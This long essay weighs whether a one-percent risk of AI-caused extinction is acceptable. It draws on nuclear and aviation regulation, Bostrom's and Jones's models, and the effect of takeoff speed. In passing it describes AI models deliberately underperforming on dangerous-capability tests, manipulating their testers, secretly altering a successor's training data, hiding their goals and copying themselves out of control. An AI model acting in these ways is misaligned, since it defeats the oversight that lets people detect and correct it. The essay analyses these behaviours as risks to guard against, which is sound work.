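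Even a perfect American election couldn't give consent for the people at risk who live elsewhere, about 96% of the total. Requiring consent also doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, since a well-informed public might approve a 2% risk or refuse one of 0.001%. Anyone who bases the case on consent should therefore object to companies deciding alone, whatever the odds.

People who profit from a risk usually have to cover some of the damage. PolicyRisk reports that American launch companies must insure against harm to others, typically for $100 million to $500 million, before they can fly. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to claim on a policy. An AI company's owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But an owner willing to take a one-percent chance of death for a vast fortune is imposing the same chance on people who would get none of the money.

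Other industries can also learn from their disasters. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and have the rest of the fleet repaired. ONR likewise expects nuclear operators to keep revising their safety cases as incidents occur. Much of the safety of flying comes from lessons learned from fatal crashes. If people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, they can't correct the mistake afterwards, so developers have to meet the limit at the first attempt.

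Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying, and societal risk is the chance of an event with many fatalities, a distinction that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces to Starr. ONR's limit on the risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people is a tenth of its limit on the risk to a single person, on the grounds that such an accident could have serious regional or national consequences. The FAA's proposed launch rules likewise added a measure of how many casualties to expect if a failure happens, so that a rocket could no longer qualify on a low average risk alone.

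### Guesses against failure data

Critics object that regulators base their figures on counted failures, whereas the one-percent figure for AI is a guess. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that even much more ordinary uses of AI, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate.

A society doesn't need failure data to choose a limit, though. It can set the maximum acceptable chance of extinction at one in a million without having seen an extinction. It does need data to find out whether a particular AI system meets that limit, so the objection has force there.

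Nuclear regulators face a milder version of the problem, because serious accidents are so rare that engineers have to calculate their probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), engineers first calculated that the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, a plant in the same state with the same reactor design and owner. They later revised this to twice as likely. The organisation also says that a backup shutdown system in reactors built by General Electric has proved much less reliable than calculated.

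So nuclear figures are less reliable than the objection assumes. But that revision changed the comparison by a factor of six or seven, while the two sides' final estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI differed by a factor of more than 150. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that subjective probabilities can at least capture this uncertainty. They can, but they don't provide the kind of evidence that engineers have about valves.

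A better reply is that regulators don't relax their standards because data are missing. ONR wants a more rigorous demonstration of safety when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. A company that couldn't work out whether its new reactor was likely to melt down would not get permission to run it. Häggström therefore thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

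Häggström doubts that their present tests can do this. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and a clever enough model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If it is good at manipulating people, the first people it can manipulate are the staff who test it. OpenAI released GPT-5, the model he was writing about, the day after the date on his paper. Nothing terrible happened, but we would expect that whether the risk was zero or one percent.

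Regulators also use methods that don't depend on estimating the overall probability of a disaster. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), nuclear and aviation safety start from a fixed list of scenarios that a design must withstand, and engineers then use probabilities to find risks the list misses. A regulator could give AI developers a similar list. For example, it might require a company to show that it could shut down a model that had copied itself elsewhere, however unlikely the company thought such copying was.

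However, everybody agrees that a reactor's core contains enough radioactive material to kill people. There is no such agreement about the dangers of AI, so campaigners need specific reasons for their fears before they can ask developers for the same proof.

### Benefits, and the bombs people already live with

Regulators also weigh benefits and costs, which the aeroplane question leaves out. The basic legal duty of British nuclear operators is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which doesn't require unlimited spending on tiny improvements. Starr estimated that the risk people will accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they might accept 125 times the risk for five times the benefit. If that held for superintelligence, fairly modest gains could make a one-percent risk acceptable by the British standard for one person. But Starr derived the rule from ordinary activities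 that kill a few people at a time, so it may not apply to extinction.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that other things threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save it from them. Häggström says only that his own is far below the present risk, which he puts above 10%. He also warns against treating anyone's figure as a fresh allowance for each new model.

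In nuclear regulation, benefits count for much less once a risk is in the unacceptable range. An old plant that exceeds ONR's level may keep running only if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, and inspectors then look for a plan to lower it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would let AI companies depart from other industries' norms if they justify it, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. That seems a fair way to treat the comparison. The comparison means that people who want to take a one-percent risk should have to make the case for it, though it doesn't prove that one percent is always too much.

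Another objection is that societies already live with larger dangers. I find this one harder to compare with ordinary regulations. Some analysts put the chance of nuclear war at around one percent a year, yet governments keep their nuclear weapons.

Critics add that climate change or a natural pandemic might also carry a one-percent chance of global catastrophe, yet hardly any environmentalists want to halt all industry immediately.

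People can tolerate a danger without approving of it, however. No public ever voted for a yearly chance of nuclear war. Governments keep nuclear weapons largely because their rivals have them, and many people consider the result a terrible failure that nobody should repeat. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors. Climate change builds up over decades, so governments can cut emissions in stages and check the results. They could not do this with a superintelligence that had already escaped control. The comparison does show that states often exempt themselves from the standards they set for companies. If governments come to see superintelligence as a weapon they must have before their rivals, safety standards like those for airliners will probably not restrain them.

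### Has anyone set a limit for AI?

There is little evidence about what risk of extinction the public would accept. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence, but someone who wants that might accept a risk of 1% or only one in a billion. One informal online poll asked for the lowest probability of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but at most seven people answered, and they were readers of a forum where people often discuss such risks.

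AI companies have not filled the gap. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds in these frameworks are still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research describes what a model can do without specifying how likely a disaster may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also contrasts AI with aviation and nuclear power on this point.

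A company might promise extra security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If it adds the security and then releases the model, it has kept its promise, whether the remaining chance of a catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance, because readers had to infer the tolerance from the capability thresholds. It recommended stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability together with a severity, such as a number of deaths.

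Governments have not set a number either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and companies that sign it must define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* reported in April 2026 that no major jurisdiction had decided on acceptable failure rates even for ordinary high-risk AI. It recommends setting those rates through public deliberation and having standards bodies turn them into technical rules.

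Russell has asked governments to do this for each type of consequence. He told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main companies would all like to stop racing, but that any who stopped alone would fall behind competitors and be fired by angry investors. A company that adopted one of Russell's limits by itself would face the same pressure to drop it.

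## The case for accepting the risk, and the replies

The aeroplane question assumes that people who stay at home will be safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a drastic advance in medicine nearly everyone alive today will die within a century. Superintelligence might provide that advance, so Bostrom thinks a risk far above one percent can be worth taking for the sake of people alive now.

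This surprised many of Bostrom's readers, because few people had done more to make extinction by AI a serious subject. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström notes that Bostrom still considers such an extinction plausible. Bostrom reaches his new conclusion by weighing that danger against what people would otherwise lose.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, among others, compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play can expect to live for decades, and playing and surviving gains them nothing. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably live for several more months without an operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many years of better health. Not operating is safer on any given day, but a patient who keeps putting off the operation for that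 reason will die of the disease.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new treatments hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

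(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success would raise the average only to 60 years, x must be below about 33%. In general, x must be below 1 − L₀/L₁, where L₀ is life expectancy without superintelligence and L₁ is life expectancy after a successful launch.

For a one-percent risk, L₁ has to be at least 40/0.99, or about 40.4 years, so an average gain of about five months would offset the risk. Anyone who judges the launch only by average life expectancy and believes superintelligence would cure even a few major diseases should accept a one-percent risk if the alternative is never launching.

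In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that life expectancy rises, and leaves out who gains and how people feel about risking their lives. He also seems less than certain of the general conclusion. In his working paper, he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on the forum, he calls it "plausible".

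### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other things. These are some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 1% | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
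|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | launch now | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | launch now | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 7 weeks | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months |

The wait is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If the research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and if progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept.

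The model's rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year. These values give a p* of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes eight months to fall to p*. If it starts at 5%, it is already below p*, so there is no reason to wait.

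A low starting risk favours an early launch because waiting can reduce the risk only slightly. In the model, each year of waiting carries about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else first. If the risk from AI is only 1%, eliminating it completely would justify a delay of at most about five months.

However, that 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay. It assumes that people with an average of 40 years left die at a constant rate, whereas most people alive today are far from old age. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is about 0.76% a year. Using that rate, removing a one-percent risk would be worth a delay of about a year and a half. If the risk started at 5% and halved every year, the best wait would be about two years instead of seven months. The correction suggests that Bostrom's shortest waits are much too short, though it doesn't justify an indefinite ban.

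Other adjustments also favour more caution. If people value each successive year 3% less simply because it is further away, the 1,400-year life expectancy counts as only about 33 years and the 40-year one as about 18. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking then drops from 97% to 44%. (If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, the same discounting favours launching sooner.) People also tend to be cautious about their own lives, and few would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom therefore lets each additional year of life add less value than the one before. Even then, with a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in his model is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five.

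Bostrom bases his practical advice on a version of his model in which safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. They can run it in confinement, probe it for faults and use its abilities to help. He assumes that the risk then falls at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, developers get the most safety for the least delay by building the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In six of his eight scenarios, the risk has already been falling for 5 to 20 years by the time the system exists. If the initial risk is 20%, the best policy in seven of the eight scenarios is to pause for between about four months and 1.3 years once the system exists, and in the eighth it is not to pause. If the initial risk is 1%, the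 best policy in all eight is not to pause.

That last result assumes that everyone knows the risk is 1%. Bostrom also tries a version in which developers start with no idea whether it is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and learn more from occasional tests. They then wait up to 1.6 years on average before launching a system whose true risk is 1%, because good test results take time to accumulate. This version is much closer to our situation, since nobody has measured the risk, and it gives developers a reason to pause even if the system later turns out to be safe.

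### Who counts?

All these calculations take a person-affecting view. They leave out everyone who will be born only if humanity survives.

In 2003, Bostrom worked out what follows if all possible future people count equally. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes almost none of the time in which people could live, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. For people who want as many good lives as possible, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Some people who care greatly about the distant future now dispute that ranking. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the future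 have comparable expected value.

The 2003 paper also noted that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed. The 2026 paper develops this point at length and leaves the other perspective for later work, which Bostrom says may never get done. Häggström objects to these priorities. If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one viewpoint, but politicians may still read the paper as advice. Bostrom says the paper supports no particular policy by itself, but he then offers the harbour maxim as its practical upshot.

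The best-known difficulty for the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem. Delaying superintelligence would change when people meet and have children, so before long the population would consist of different individuals. Suppose a hurried launch gives later generations lives barely worth living, while a careful one gives different people wonderful lives. On a strict person-affecting view, the hurried launch wrongs no one in those later generations, because they would not otherwise have existed. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views, but a growing number accept this conclusion, and others have devised versions of the view that avoid it.

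Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in the discussion of Bostrom's paper. He argued that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to stake humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and if enough had, nobody would be here now. He also suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, even though it would shorten no one's life.

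Defenders of the paper replied that people care far more about their parents and children than about the distant future. One of them cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. That is good evidence against the idea that most people share Bostrom's 2003 outlook. But people can reject that outlook and still want humanity to continue, and even a modest wish for this changes the results a great deal.

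A commenter who rebuilt the model showed how much concern for later generations lengthens the wait before launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait eleven years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 6%. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If the risk started at 1%, they would wait more than four years instead of launching at once.

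Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years omits some of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also said he would defend the person-affecting view only as one element of ethics that deserves a hearing, not as the whole. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He adds that the paper never mentions consent, which a patient normally has to give before an operation. Failed surgery is also a poor comparison for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves family and friends behind.

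### What would success bring, and to whom?

The case for accepting a one-percent risk requires an average gain of only five months, so the figure of 1,400 years hardly matters. The use of an average matters much more. If 2.4 million people each gained 1,360 years and the other 8.2 billion gained nothing, the average gain would be five months. The risk would then be acceptable under the simple formula, even though more than 99.9% of people would have run a one-percent risk of death for no benefit. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatments, the average gain would be about four hours.

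Even if everyone gets the treatments, some people have much more to lose than others. A one-percent chance of immediate death shortens life expectancy by about seven months for someone with 60 years left, and by about one month for someone with eight years left. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many philosophers think it should, this is another argument for launching early. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short response on the same forum, adds that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy, so its leaders have personal reasons to hurry.

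The response also criticises Bostrom for leaving out fates worse than death, and other commenters gave examples, such as AI giving a few people permanent control over everyone else. If the one-percent risk is of a thousand years of misery rather than a quick death, and each of those years is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the gain needed to offset it rises from five months to more than ten years.

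Another weakness is that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine would greatly reduce the harm of waiting. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence fifty years from now, when it would be much safer. Specialised AI might help to develop such medicine without being able to outwit people. Critics complain that Bostrom models many other uncertainties in detail but never estimates the chance of achieving long life without superintelligence. The complaint is fair because a good chance of doing so would undermine the comparison with a patient who has only one possible cure.

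One commenter found it ironic that the argument works equally well for cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that doctors can later revive them. If life expectancy is all that matters, even a small chance that cryonics works is worth having, and its failure would not kill everyone else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods preserve people well enough. Hardly anyone has signed up, though, which is some evidence that most people value a chance of enormously long life less than his calculations assume.

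### More money or longer lives?

Most politicians promise economic growth from AI and say much less about rejuvenation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* the following year, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for both benefits.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people get. With γ at 2, the value of life Jones uses gives a year of ordinary American life a score of 6 and a year of infinite wealth a score of only 7.

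Those two scores are enough to estimate an acceptable risk. If AI brought infinite wealth at once, and people would otherwise stay at today's income forever, a society should accept a risk of at most 1/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring people much of that gain without AI, which halves the limit to 7% in Jones's model.

Jones then supposes that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks worth taking:

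| γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life raises the limit on acceptable risk so much because its value isn't capped in the way the benefit of extra wealth is. When γ is 3, halving the death rate justifies taking a far larger risk than infinite wealth does.

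Every figure in the table is above one percent, though not by much when the benefits are only financial and γ is 3. The limit falls to 0.9% in one further case, where society gives later years more weight, γ is 3, and AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life. If AI also lengthens life, giving later years more weight pushes the limit above 90%, because all the later generations live longer too. So caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health.

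Jones also considers a version in which the danger continues for as long as society uses the AI. Each year of use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is worth about six years' consumption, so that chance is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. With γ at 1, society should keep going for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should not start. Jones admits that he made up both rates to show how the trade-off works. Because doubling the risk changes the answer from 40 years to none, a precise answer is of little use when the estimate of risk could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

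Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view could lead to lower limits. His calculations also assume that nobody can make AI safer by waiting. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses for safety work, and the version corrected for a coding error in August 2025 finds more cases in which society should pause. Society also seems to have many cheaper ways to reduce the risk, since it spends far less on safety than Jones's later work recommends. A limit of 5% or 30% is the most risk a society should accept once it has run out of better options, and society evidently still has some.

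### Other dangers, rivals and pauses

Another argument for taking the risk, besides longer life and greater wealth, is that superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom suggests it might help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. Suppose such dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would end them all. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk. If the risk from AI is 10% now and falls by a tenth each year, the delay removes 6.5 points, so waiting is much safer. If the risk is only 1% now and falls at the same rate, the delay removes 0.65 points, so waiting is slightly more dangerous.

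Even people who care only about humanity's survival should accept this as a serious argument against waiting to remove the last one percent of risk. But it works only if superintelligence ends the other dangers without adding new ones, and some of those dangers, such as AI-designed weapons, may grow as AI improves. Critics of the paper also pointed out that humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. Bostrom answered that such a war would still be devastating for the people alive at the time. His answer is right on the person-affecting view, but it is irrelevant to someone whose aim is to prevent extinction.

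Executives and governments more often argue that if they don't build superintelligence, a less careful rival will. Suppose a careful company would run a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless one would run a 3% risk. If the careful company stops, the careless one has an even chance of succeeding. Stopping then leaves a 1.5% risk, so the careful company lowers the danger by going ahead.

But every company can think of itself as the careful one. If two of them reason this way, both continue, and the race leaves each less time for safety work. The same reasoning would justify taking a 10% risk because a rival would take a 30% risk, so it can't show that any particular risk is acceptable. At most it excuses a company that cannot influence its rivals. It gives governments that can regulate all the companies, or make agreements with each other, a reason to restrain everyone at once. Such agreements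 are hard to enforce, and Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat in secret. He finds it more attractive for whoever is ahead to use its lead for safety work, because that needs no treaty and ends when a competitor catches up. However, he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead.

Bostrom's last argument is that trying to stop could make things worse. A pause might push research into military programmes or into less cooperative countries. Enforcing it might require intrusive surveillance, and politicians might never lift it. If companies kept making better chips and algorithms in the meantime, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended, which would give people less time to adapt than steady progress would. A pause that came too early might also leave people unwilling to accept another when they needed one.

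One commenter replied that many items on this list describe pauses that fail, which is a reason for governments to design a better one. A pause that also covers chips and algorithms, for example, would not let advances in them build up and cause a sudden leap when the pause ends. Governments already control nuclear material without becoming totalitarian. These replies are convincing about what a good pause could do, but not about what governments would agree to. A badly enforced pause could cause the harms of delay and still leave much of the original danger. Bostrom concedes that even unsuccessful campaigns for a pause might do some good, for instance by bringing more money into safety research.

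### When both sides accept one percent

Suppose that Bostrom and a campaigner agree that launching superintelligence now carries exactly a one-percent chance of killing everyone. They could still disagree about how long to wait if waiting would remove that risk completely:

| What counts | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy of existing people, in Bostrom's model | 5 months |
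| The same, at today's actual death rate | about 1.5 years |
| The same model, for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | nearly 5 years |
| All future people, for a billion years | 10 million years |

Better forecasts of AI would not make these answers agree. The first two differ because of the number of people who die while the world waits, which anyone can look up. The remaining differences come from disagreement about how much existing people owe to those who come later.

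They may also disagree about what happens without a launch. In Bostrom's view, everyone would otherwise die of age or disease. A campaigner might expect medicine to improve anyway, or superintelligence to be built twenty years later by more careful people, and either would make the same one-percent risk harder to justify.

Finally, they may disagree about whether a large enough benefit can justify the risk at all. Bostrom notes that his "probability of doom" could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. In response, one critic asked whether it would be right to kill 97% of people to give the remaining 3% very long lives, as the simple model implies. At one percent, the launch would kill 82 million people chosen at random, and everyone else could expect to live 1,400 years. Most people would probably call that mass murder, even though it gives each person the same odds as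 a one-percent chance of extinction and, unlike extinction, leaves survivors who can have children.

Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. He also said the lottery would divide people very unequally into winners and losers, which some people think is wrong in itself. The first reply depends on whether building superintelligence counts as "allowing" something, a description that fits a government that declines to ban it better than the company that switches it on.

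## What a short takeoff does to the argument about one percent

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, and three of them get worse as takeoff gets shorter.

Self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. An AI can start work on its successor at once, while safety researchers, company boards and legislators still need time to understand the present model. AI may speed up safety research too, but it can do much less to speed up legislation because, as Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner.

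A short takeoff also means bigger jumps between models. Suppose takeoff covers six years' worth of progress and a laboratory finishes a new model every two months. A four-month takeoff would produce only two new models, each three years of ordinary progress better than the last. A four-year takeoff would produce 24, each only about three months of progress better. With the smaller jumps, people could see what a slightly dangerous model does before anyone builds a very dangerous one.

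A shorter takeoff also widens the leader's advantage. A company three months ahead of its rival is ahead by four and a half years of ordinary progress in that four-month takeoff, but by only four and a half months in the four-year one. Ord thinks a wider gap makes it more likely that one company or country ends up with all the power.

Ord's remaining reason is that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. This depends less on the speed of takeoff because it can happen whenever AI builds its own successors, although a longer takeoff gives people more time to notice.

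### A warning that takes six months

Suppose staff catch a model secretly altering its successor's training data one month into takeoff, and a government needs six months to turn this warning into a rule. If takeoff lasts four months, the rule arrives three months after superintelligence. If it lasts four years, the rule arrives 41 months before superintelligence, and the government has time to find out whether the rule works and write a better one.

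Other safeguards take more or less time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that most measures in one bill now before Congress would start only after 18 months. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the technology to let the United States and China inspect each other's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. The other times in this table are guesses:

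| Safeguard | Time needed | Four-month takeoff | Four-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown of a suspicious training run | minutes | works, if it already exists | works |
| Order from an official who already has the power to halt a model | 2 weeks | works, if the company reports promptly | works |
| Company withdraws the model and trains a replacement | 2 months | once at most | many times |
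| New rule | 6 months | too late | works, with time for revisions |
| New law with an 18-month delay | 18 months, plus the time to pass it | too late | works for the last two years or so |
| Inspections under a US–China deal | 1 to 2 years, plus negotiations | too late | works for the last year or two |

In the four-month case, the only safeguards that help much are those already in place and those a company can apply within weeks. Someone who says governments should deal with problems as they come up is therefore assuming a long takeoff, perhaps without realising it. They are also assuming there will be a warning, and there might not be one if the model is good at hiding its goals.

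### Counting speed twice

The possibility of a takeoff too short for anyone to react raises the risk above one percent only if the one-percent estimate doesn't already include it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a short takeoff a 40% chance. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 2.2% if takeoff is short and 0.2% if it is long, which makes 1% overall. If new evidence convinces her that takeoff will be short, she should raise her overall estimate to 2.2%. But suppose 1% was instead her estimate for a short takeoff, with the same 0.2% for a long one. Her overall estimate was then 0.52%, and the new evidence should raise it only to 1%.

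If someone would lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe on learning that takeoff would last ten years, her estimate already includes some added risk from a fast takeoff. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% probably does, since he worries mainly about future models that improve themselves. The estimates from the 2023 survey of researchers probably include much less, because most respondents thought a quick jump to vastly superhuman AI was unlikely. A respondent who has since come to expect a short takeoff could reasonably give a higher number today.

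How much a short takeoff raises the risk depends on the starting estimate. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* observes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't raise the risk much. If the risk is 10% and there would otherwise be no explosion, a fast one could raise it a great deal. An estimate that starts at one percent could rise even further.

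Few people publish separate estimates for different speeds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes close, with figures it offers only as an example. In that example, the chance of an irreversible takeover is 75% if AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually everything in a year and a half. With regulation that slows development when it looks dangerous, the chance falls to about 40%, though some of that fall comes from safety measures other than delay. The 75% already includes the effect of going at full speed.

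Even when an estimate fully allows for speed, speed can still affect what people do next. A one-percent risk might combine a 10% chance that present methods are dangerous with a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are. In a four-year takeoff, people might learn from early models whether the methods are dangerous. If they recognised dangerous methods four times out of five and stopped in time, the risk would fall from 1% to 0.2%. In a four-month takeoff they would probably learn too late, and the risk would stay near 1%. This is a good reason to be more willing to start a slow takeoff than a fast one, provided that the 1% left out the chance of stopping. If it already included that chance, subtracting it again would count it twice and make the risk look too low.

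A short takeoff also leaves the public less time to withdraw its permission. A public that agreed to a one-percent risk could change its mind two years into a four-year takeoff. In a four-month takeoff, the decision to start is in practice the only one anybody gets to make, so the evidence has to be good enough when that decision is made.

### Planning for the early date

In January 2026, one advocate of a global pause argued that people planning for AGI should use the date by which it has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the date they usually use, by which it is more likely than not to have arrived. Based on public forecasts, he put the 10% date at the end of 2026. He wanted a treaty banning superintelligence before then, because AGI could automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence. Adapting an analogy from Stuart Russell, he argued that if astronomers thought an alien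 spacecraft had a one-in-ten chance of arriving within the year, people would prepare far more urgently than they are preparing for AI.

The argument is right about lead times. If governments finish a treaty on the median date for AGI, there is an even chance that AGI will arrive first. A short takeoff strengthens the point because it leaves no time to finish the treaty after AGI arrives.

Several people who replied rejected the numbers. One put the chance of AGI in 2026 at no more than 10%, and the chance of doom if it arrived at no more than 10%, which makes the risk for the year at most 1%. He still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on. Another put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. On that view, the 10% date is at least a decade away, and the same rule gives no reason to hurry. The rule doesn't settle their argument because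 they disagree about the date it depends on.

Another critic pointed out that one of the forecasts counts AGI as having arrived when a single system passes a version of the Turing test, solves language puzzles, does well on a school mathematics exam and plays an old video game. A company could train one model to do all four without making it any good at AI research. He suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, which seems clearly better. The campaigner agreed that the ability to do AI research was what mattered, but worried that by the time anyone could confirm that a system had it, it would be too late to act.

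With less than a month of 2026 left, AGI does not appear to have arrived. That hardly refutes the forecast, since an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. But a government that followed the rule and acted every time the chance reached 10% would usually act too early, and voters might stop listening.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the government does. Preparing inspections or negotiating a treaty does little harm, and the work stays useful if AGI arrives later. A ban on superintelligence alone also does little harm if nobody is close to building it. Halting the training of ordinary models does much more, because people lose useful products whether or not superintelligence was near. It seems sensible to prepare for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and to demand more evidence before halting all training.

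### Bans until superintelligence is safe

In October 2025, public figures including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed their statement. It gives no probability of catastrophe or length of takeoff, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% can both sign it.

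The policy writer Dean Ball objected that no one would want to sign the policy the statement implies, since enforcing it would require a global body with enormous power. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue until somebody proved superintelligence safe. Alexander answered that people can agree on an aim before they agree on the means. Tegmark added that reformers had called for a ban on child labour without first defining it.

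A short takeoff makes it harder to put off deciding how a ban would work. If AI can go from doing AI research to superintelligence in four months, and the law forbids only superintelligence, regulators would have just those four months to step in before the law is broken. One supporter of the statement wanted it to cover AGI for a similar reason.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's proposed treaty, which would stop development before AI can automate AI research. They think takeoff might last "months or a few years". MIRI expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% risk, which they call unacceptable.

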